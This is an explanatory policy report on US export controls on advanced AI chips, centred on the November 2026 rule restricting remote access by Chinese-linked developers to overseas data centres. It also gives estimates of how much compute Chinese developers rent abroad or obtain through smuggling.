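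A company may need the Bureau's licence to export an item from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or make an in-country transfer. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so it can happen without the item moving. The newest rule relies heavily on this.

### The foreign direct product rule

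An H100 chip may go from TSMC's plant in Taiwan to a server maker elsewhere in Asia, and then to a data centre in a third country, without ever entering the United States. US law can still cover the sale through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to a foreign-made item if it meets two conditions. The maker must have used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The item must also be going to a destination or customer that the rule covers.

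Advanced chips nearly always meet the foreign direct product rule's production condition, because every leading plant uses American machines and most designers use American software. The rule's reach therefore depends on which destinations and customers it covers, and the United States can add more without the consent of the country where the chips are made. It applied the rule to Huawei in 2020 and to advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced further versions, mainly for chipmaking equipment.

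A controlled chip also stays under US law after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a board or server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. American officials have no general right to inspect a plant in Taiwan or a data centre in Malaysia. But a company that ignores the rule risks losing access to American chips, software and machines, which few companies in the industry could do without.

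### Total processing performance

The export rules put advanced chips in a category called 3A090. Computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090, and a set of related entries covers other equipment built around the same chips. The rules identify the chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed adjusted for the length of the numbers a chip handles:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*.

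Here *M* is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and *b* is the length of the numbers in bits. A multiply-accumulate step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula counts it as two operations. The H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the result is the same. Without the adjustment, a manufacturer could make a chip look slower or faster by quoting its speed on numbers of a different length.

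Any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 falls in the most tightly controlled part of the category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Smaller chips can fall there too, because in October 2023 the Bureau added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the limit was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips. The Bureau also dropped an earlier test based on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia had responded to that test by selling Chinese buyers chips with slower links.

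### The headquarters test

The October 2022 controls mainly restricted chips by destination. A Chinese company could not import an H100 into China, but its subsidiary in Singapore could buy one there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. Since November 2023, a sale anywhere in the world has needed a licence if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is. The rules call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, which also includes Russia and Iran.

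The Bureau also began to require licences for chips going to more than 20 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It would normally approve those applications but refuse ones from the embargoed countries. A Saudi company and the Saudi subsidiary of a Chinese company could therefore expect opposite decisions on applications for the same chips, for data centres in the same city.

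The test required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not mention renting, so it seemed to leave out an important case. If an operator in Malaysia bought chips and rented their computing power to a Chinese developer, most companies assumed that the chips were for the operator. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips in the following years.

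### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this arrangement with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that varied by country.

The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, formed a favoured group whose companies could buy chips with few limits. Embargoed countries remained almost entirely shut out. Most of the world faced caps. A buyer there could import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Beyond that, a country could receive 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though data-centre companies that met strict security conditions could get more. According to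 the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers in the favoured group had to promise not to move chips outside the group or rent their computing power to customers outside it.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, again with an exception for the favoured countries. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone could already download them.

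None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. But it left the rule's text in the regulations, and that text had rewritten parts of the older controls. For the next year companies could not be sure which of those older controls still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance that the headquarters test still applied to subsidiaries wherever they operated, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

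### The January 2026 opening to China

In the meantime, the administration had loosened restrictions on direct sales to China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence to send advanced chips there. It then moved to case-by-case review for commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, as long as applicants met certain conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of 20,919 is just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it does not qualify.

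The conditions included independent tests in the United States to confirm what the chips could do, but no tests of the models that Chinese buyers would train on them.

The opening has not led to lasting sales of the H200, the best permitted chip. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Until November 2026, then, a Chinese developer that wanted faster chips could not expect to buy them but could apparently rent them abroad.

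### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November 2026, and the rule took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies even though the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

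The central requirement concerns data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", or will do so. Covered companies are the ones that already fail the headquarters test. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. For H100s, the threshold is

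12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96,

so 758 of them exceed it. National Law Review makes the same conversion for other hardware.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72, and four racks of B300s are enough.

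This is a small amount of computing power by frontier standards. At a third of peak speed, 758 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. They would need nearly eight months to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 32 years to match Grok 4's training run. American access rules therefore apply to much smaller projects than European or Californian safety laws do. The new threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence, although the Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped and the new rule counts computing power that covered companies can use.

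An operator cannot lower the count by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads over a network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not settle whether an operator must combine the access it gives to separate restricted developers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s from the same site, the operator would be over the limit only if their access were combined.

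The Bureau reviews licence applications case by case and allows none of its usual exceptions. In principle, case-by-case review makes the newest chips easier to rent than to buy. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Bureau still presumes it will refuse most direct sales to China, apart from the slower chips covered by the January policy. A data centre applying to rent B200s to a Chinese developer does not face that presumption, though the Bureau may still refuse the application.

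### Chips that are already installed

Ordinary export controls apply when goods change hands, but the November rule also covers later changes in how chips are used. If an operator lawfully imports chips for local customers and then starts renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to a restricted developer, the Bureau treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a licence. This applies even if the chips stay in the same building or the operator had no part in the original import.

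Under its *de minimis* provisions, US export law normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies cannot rely on those provisions if they know that the chips inside will serve a forbidden use.

Operators already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. They must hold the licence by 17 February 2027, not just have applied for it, or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that anything above 12,000,000 TPP counts, but operators that misjudge the threshold risk restrictions on their supply of chips.

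According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule can also apply when a data centre serves a company from an unrestricted country, if that company trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. An operator in Norway might therefore need a licence to serve a Norwegian customer with no Chinese owners, because of that customer's work for a Chinese company.

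### Two layers of customer checks

These controls depend on what suppliers know about data centres they do not run, so the Bureau requires know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier establishes who its customers are and who owns them. The data centre must check whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The chip supplier must obtain enough information about those checks to show the Bureau that they took place. The checks cover control as well as ownership to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to avoid the rule.

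If a requirement applies only when a supplier knows of a forbidden use, the supplier can benefit from not asking questions. The November rule is meant to remove that advantage. If a data centre cannot or will not supply the information, the Bureau treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt, get a licence or give up the sale.

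Because of the words "or cannot", a host state would put its supply of new American chips at risk if it passed a secrecy law that stopped operators from revealing their customers, perhaps to attract developers who wanted privacy. Its operators would be unable to satisfy their suppliers. Even without such a law, operators may have to renegotiate their existing rental contracts, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns may not give them the right to ask for the information they now need.

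The Bureau can also tell a company in writing that a certain shipment needs a licence, which removes any argument about what the company knew. It can put pressure on governments too, and it warns in the rule that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.

### The older control and the 50% test

In the preamble to the November rule, the Bureau argues that the 2023 headquarters test has always covered more than chips sold directly to Chinese companies. It considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company also if that company paid for them, even indirectly, or if it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power.

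This older control has no minimum size, so it can apply where the new one does not. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a restricted developer. Those 600 chips total about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but they make up 60% of the site, so the older control applies. If the operator instead has 10,000 H100s and rents out 1,000, the customer uses only a tenth of the site but has access to about 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.

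Companies that have rented out most of a data centre to a Chinese developer since 2023 may therefore have unknowingly helped to break the law. The Bureau advises companies in violation to report themselves. National Law Review mocks this as the discovery that a regulation everyone thought was missing had been there all along. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deals "contestable". Companies had good reason to read the test more narrowly, because the Bureau had told them for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

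### Five countries and the Emirates

The rule also requires a licence to bring advanced chips into Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. The Bureau now requires this because it sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country for which they were not licensed. It will consider how well each country enforces export controls and works with American officials, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries.

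A supplier needs no licence under this part if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the supplier must report each month what it shipped, how fast the chips are and who received them. A hyperscaler such as Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for the permission a Malaysian operator would need. Both still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a restricted developer, because the data-centre control makes no exception for American operators.

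The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, which also vary by company. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule that kept the licence requirement but exempted Emirati government agencies and approved companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and X.AI. G42, the Emirati owner of Stargate UAE, received approval for only 270 days, after which it must become a "U.S. company" or apply again.

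These terms affect who can use a haven. American law largely determines which companies can bring chips into the Emirates, and it mostly favours companies that already have many. A new Emirati developer would be as free from safety rules there as OpenAI, but would find it much harder to get chips for training.

### Chips of one's own design

A company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips may try to design its own and have a foundry abroad make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by putting the burden on foundries. The Bureau presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip until someone shows otherwise.

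Before November 2026 there were several ways to do that, listed in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau could have approved or authorised the designer, or the foundry or an approved packaging company could verify that the finished chip had few enough transistors. The new rule removes the transistor routes for unapproved designers in countries of concern, including China and the five countries that now need licences. It also requires a licence, whatever the destination, to supply a controlled chip to a designer that the Bureau has neither approved nor authorised.

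The foundry rule also affects non-Chinese companies. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The rule is a serious obstacle for a country that hopes to escape American chip controls by designing its own hardware, because the most advanced foundries all depend on American equipment.

### What the rule removes and leaves out

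The November rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after the government dropped plans to enforce it. This removes the country tiers, the caps, the special authorisations for data centres and the control on model weights. The Bureau kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and much of the new control depends on that scope.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from an American site. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licence under the rule to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not to rent the same number in Virginia. This gap is less alarming because American authorities can inspect a site in Virginia and seize its records, but those powers help only if the authorities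 use them.

The data-centre control also exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The Bureau exempts them because it considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier must report the arrangement to the Bureau, and the system may not generate text, images, audio, video or software, so a chatbot that recommends products would not qualify. The exemption depends on how the chips are used after installation, which usually only the operator can find out.

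How much computing power the rule will keep from Chinese developers depends on how much they were renting and whether they can replace it.

### Whether the Commerce Department can regulate a service

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act gives the Commerce Department power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. When a developer rents an H100 in Malaysia, the chip stays with the operator, and the developer sends data and receives results over a network.

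The Bureau itself used to consider this decisive. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, reasoning that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale, which quotes the passage, doubts whether the Bureau has authority for every part of the new rule.

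The Bureau now calls its control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls". Export law has long let the government block the sale of ordinary goods to someone who will use them for a forbidden purpose, such as a missile programme. On this view, the Bureau is attaching a condition to American chips rather than regulating the rental of computing power, and an operator that breaks the condition has changed the chips' end use, which the regulations define as an in-country transfer.

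This argument is strongest for new shipments, because a supplier that sends chips to a data centre knowing they will serve a restricted developer is plainly exporting something. It is weaker for chips that an operator bought years ago. Their owner, location and function do not change when a new customer arrives, so calling that a transfer is at least odd. The justification for the 90-day deadline is weaker still because, as WilmerHale points out, the rule does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. A further problem with the claim that the 2023 test always covered a data centre's majority user is that the Bureau never said so clearly while companies were signing the contracts.

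Congress has considered removing the doubt through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the Senate has not passed it, so it is not law.

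The Bureau had lobbied for the bill, but the bill makes it harder to argue that the 2018 Act already gave the Commerce Department this power. If it had, a new law would seem unnecessary. A defender of the rule could answer that Congress often confirms powers an agency already has, and that the bill would reach further because it covers the service directly. But supporters in Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority, and a company challenging the rule would describe it the same way.

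The Act also does not appear to be in the annual defence package, the quickest route into law. In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared three other chip bills for the package, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland names them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences for China and a chance to block them. As reported, none of the three bills settles whether renting out a chip is a transfer.

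Even a good legal case against the rule may not help an operator much. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations in court. An operator that won would still need to replace its chips within a few years, as they became outdated, and the Bureau's power to refuse a licence for a new shipment is much harder to dispute. A data centre that kept a restricted customer against the Bureau's wishes might therefore win in court but go out of business because it couldn't get new chips. Most operators therefore have a reason to comply with the rule whether or not it is lawful.

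### Access without a safety duty

These rules control who can get computing power but impose no safety duties on those allowed to have it. A French developer could rent 100,000 H100s in a country with no AI law and skip every safety test without breaking the November rule. A Chinese developer would need a licence for less than a hundredth of that hardware, even if it tested its models carefully.

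The Bureau regulates the customer because its rules are meant to limit what a hostile state might do with AI. Its stated worries include more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, although an unsafe model could contribute to any of these no matter who trained it.

The US could use export licences to impose safety duties. The Bureau can attach conditions to a licence, and the Diffusion Rule would have required some data centres to protect chips and model weights from theft in return for larger allocations. A later administration might demand that a licensed data centre host only developers who test their models. It would have to show that export law allows this, which would be harder than defending the present rule.

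A condition that applies only to licence holders would also miss most frontier developers. These companies are largely American, and the present rules let them send chips to their own data centres in most of the world without a licence. The condition would therefore fall mainly on foreign operators and their customers. To apply it to OpenAI or Google in a haven, the government would have to start requiring licences from companies it has been exempting by name.

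## How much computing power restricted developers obtain in third countries

Chinese developers rent roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. That is between a fifth and a third of the compute available to them. No government publishes a count, so researchers estimate these figures from company filings, press reports and court documents.

### How researchers count China's compute

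In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated the total in two ways, with two analysts who compared results only when both had finished.

The first analyst counted chips and estimated that China had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese companies had legally bought foreign chips equal to about 460,000 H100s, which is the firmest figure because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Smugglers had brought in about 450,000 more. Rentals came to about a million, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a researcher's post that cites the ChinaTalk estimate. That leaves roughly 900,000 for Chinese-made chips.

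This result depends on the unit used. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they are slow at arithmetic. That conversion greatly understates how well they run finished models.

The second analyst worked backwards from what Chinese companies do with their chips. In ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, running models for users keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips doing this work average about 55% of their capacity, so the job takes 431,000. Training takes another 128,000, a figure scaled up from the one run that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. The analyst then assumed that only a fifth of China's whole stock is working at any moment, which gives

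(431,000 + 128,000) / 0.2 = 2.8 million.

The total depends mostly on the share used in that last division. The analyst considers any share from 10% to 30% plausible; a 10% share gives a total of 5.6 million, and a 30% share gives 1.9 million. The calculation may also adjust for idle chips twice, since the 55% already accounts for some of them. The match between the two estimates therefore only weakly supports the 2.8 million figure.

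Rentals are among the hardest amounts to estimate. The researcher's post puts them between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is likely if press reports are accurate, while the upper one is an estimate of how much Chinese customers could be using of the cloud capacity that American laboratories don't use.

### Why the rented share differs between estimates

By November ChinaTalk had built a new model, which put rentals at a fifth of China's compute rather than more than a third. The share fell because the estimated total had roughly doubled, while the estimate for rentals had risen slightly since April, to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

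The Institute for Progress (IFP) made a separate estimate that counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals. *Jensen Huang is back* in The Straits Times gives IFP's figures for rentals, and *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian technology site ServerNews gives IFP's totals.

| Estimate | Total (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
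| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | about 1 million | over a third |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all compute | about 6 million (implied) | about 1.2 million | a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, compute suited to frontier training | about 3.6 million (implied) | about 1.2 million | a third |
| IFP, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million | 22% |
| IFP, end of 2027, forecast before the new US rule | 8.8 million | 2.8 million | 32% |

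The estimates are fairly close for rentals but differ on everything else. New chips can explain only part of the jump in ChinaTalk's total. The research firm IDC counted two million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and many were much slower than an H100. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from the change of model.

The share also depends on which chips count. Rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up more of the compute suited to a frontier training run. A third is the more useful figure for judging who can build the most capable models. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates the share at about 30% for all compute.

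IFP expected rentals to nearly triple in 2027 and to supply more than two-fifths of that year's growth in Chinese compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, expected slower growth, with overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies doubling by 2029 to nearly four gigawatts. Both forecasts predate the American rule of November 2026 on remote access.

### Diverted chips

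Chips smuggled into China add to the computing power that developers rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the organisation's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. The researchers used two methods. They first counted public allegations of diverted or missing chips and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. They also estimated how many sellers were active in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

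The allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the cases of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The rest of the estimate depends mainly on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected about a quarter of it, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but accepts that the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

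| Estimate of smuggled compute | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree more about the type of chips than about the number. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips, which are one Nvidia generation newer than the H100 and each count as more than two H100s.

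IFP attributes about a fifth of China's 2026 compute to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If rentals are included, over two-fifths of the total would come from chips that Chinese developers could not legally have bought.

### Johor, Batam and their tenants

Most of the rented capacity that researchers can locate is near Singapore, in the Malaysian state of Johor to the north and on the Indonesian island of Batam to the south. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites there with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

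Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at a site in Batam that Oracle uses. These figures probably exaggerate the concentration, because outsiders find large sites more easily than small ones. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also has a cluster in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

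Operators rarely name their tenants. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a customer described only as an international technology firm with a popular short-video app. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent reportedly had a five-year lease on 100,000 chips from Oracle, but Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after American officials raised concerns.

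ByteDance and Alibaba also wanted to own chips in the region. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export records showing that they had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so approval would have roughly doubled the compute available to Chinese companies abroad. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

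The department was more generous about chips for China itself. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that it approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. Tencent's share was 150,000. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Few of the approved chips reached the mainland, because Beijing also restricted them.

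### Disputed cases

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying an American model and of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. No court or agency has ruled on the allegations, according to Gear Live. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called them entirely unfounded. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation.

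Moonshot could plausibly have used servers in Thailand. A person who knows the company's operations told Reuters that it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, as The Business Times reports. Even if Moonshot did use Thai servers, it may not have broken the rules as companies understood them before November.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs of training on Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk notes that the laboratories could have got these chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, foreign-made chips have mattered to leading Chinese laboratories, but his analysis does not show whether the chips were rented in a place such as Johor or smuggled into China.

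Megaspeed is the largest case in which renting and smuggling may have overlapped. The company reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, while Nvidia had located about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, but the gap does not prove it, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. US authorities have been investigating since 2024. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

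### Large groups and newcomers

The restricted developers that obtained computing power in third countries were mainly large technology groups. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for nearly every large lease or application that has become public. One customer, probably ByteDance, provides most of the revenue at the company with the two largest Johor sites. These groups could already afford big clusters and lacked only the right to buy the chips.

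Smaller laboratories rented far less computing power abroad than the large groups did, but depended on it more. The large groups own stockpiles of Nvidia chips, design some chips of their own and get priority for the best Chinese-made ones. Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no other profitable business to support them through a long delay. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects start-ups such as Moonshot to end up renting from their larger rivals at home, according to The Straits Times. The American rule may therefore widen the gap between China's large groups and its start-ups, even though the large groups lose access to more chips.

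Moonshot is not a small developer by ordinary standards, though. The smallest documented case involved four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips a server, that is about 2,400 chips, worth tens of millions of dollars. A developer who needs only a few dozen H100s is far below the new rule's threshold of 758 and can keep renting them. Companies that only build products on other people's models have barely noticed the rule, according to an education-technology founder interviewed in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

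### How much time the November rule could cost

ChinaTalk has modelled how many months the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute. The model counts installed chips, including those rented abroad, but only in clusters of more than 2,000, because frontier training needs large clusters.

The result depends most on how much renting the rule stops. Each tenth of China's rented compute that it stops adds a little over a month to the delay in China's frontier compute by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's headline estimate is a six-month delay, which implies that the rule stops slightly more than half of the rented compute. At the same rate, stopping a fifth would delay Chinese developers by just over two months, and stopping nine-tenths would delay them by about ten.

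A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If a country loses a share *r* of its compute, and that compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the loss sets it back by

t = ln(1 / (1 − r)) / ln(g).

Losing all the rentals would take away a third of China's frontier compute. IFP expected total Chinese compute to grow 1.9-fold in 2027. Together, these figures imply a setback of about seven and a half months, whereas ChinaTalk's rate gives roughly eleven. ChinaTalk's figure is probably higher because rentals would have become a larger share of Chinese compute by 2028 if the United States had done nothing.

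None of this measures a delay in what Chinese models can do. Distillation and other borrowing have kept America's capability lead to about half what IFP would expect from its compute lead. If the same proportion applied here, losing six months of compute would set Chinese developers back about three months in capability. The setback may now be larger, because Anthropic and OpenAI began to obstruct distillation at about the same time.

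The early signs fit a delay of some months. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the barriers to distillation. One source told Reuters that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin Feng that the barriers to distillation would slow minor updates first, and that losing rented chips would mostly hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. These predictions were made within weeks of the rule, some by people with a reason to complain about it.

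### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that chip controls are self-defeating in the long run because they give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Pak (2026) reports in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* that Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, thinks the rule will slow Chinese AI companies but is great news for the country's chip industry.

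Chinese chipmakers are growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Its 28% share of the market was close to Nvidia's 34%. The industry's first-half profits rose by 2,850%, according to Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage*. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors by 2028, while Morgan Stanley expects a slower rise, to 70% by the end of the decade.

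However, Huawei's market share is a poor guide to how many chips it can supply, because the share rose partly as a result of a 44% fall in Nvidia's shipments to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2026, and that Huawei's most powerful chip is about half as fast as an H100. China would need 2.4 million of those Huawei chips to replace 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents. Making them would take Huawei's entire output for more than two years at its early 2026 rate, and other customers are already waiting for its chips. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder told investors that the company had asked for 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000 (Tom's Hardware, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

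Memory is the main bottleneck. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, now produces an older generation of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of that memory is usable. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone.

Looser controls also seem unlikely to slow Chinese chipmaking. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published by Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Beijing expects Washington to cut off chips at any time and will subsidise its own industry whatever the current rule is. Events in 2026 support this. When the United States allowed H200 sales, Beijing made companies seek approval for each purchase and told them to find Chinese alternatives. The earlier controls probably strengthened China's resolve to make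 its own chips, but the United States cannot undo that by renting chips to China.

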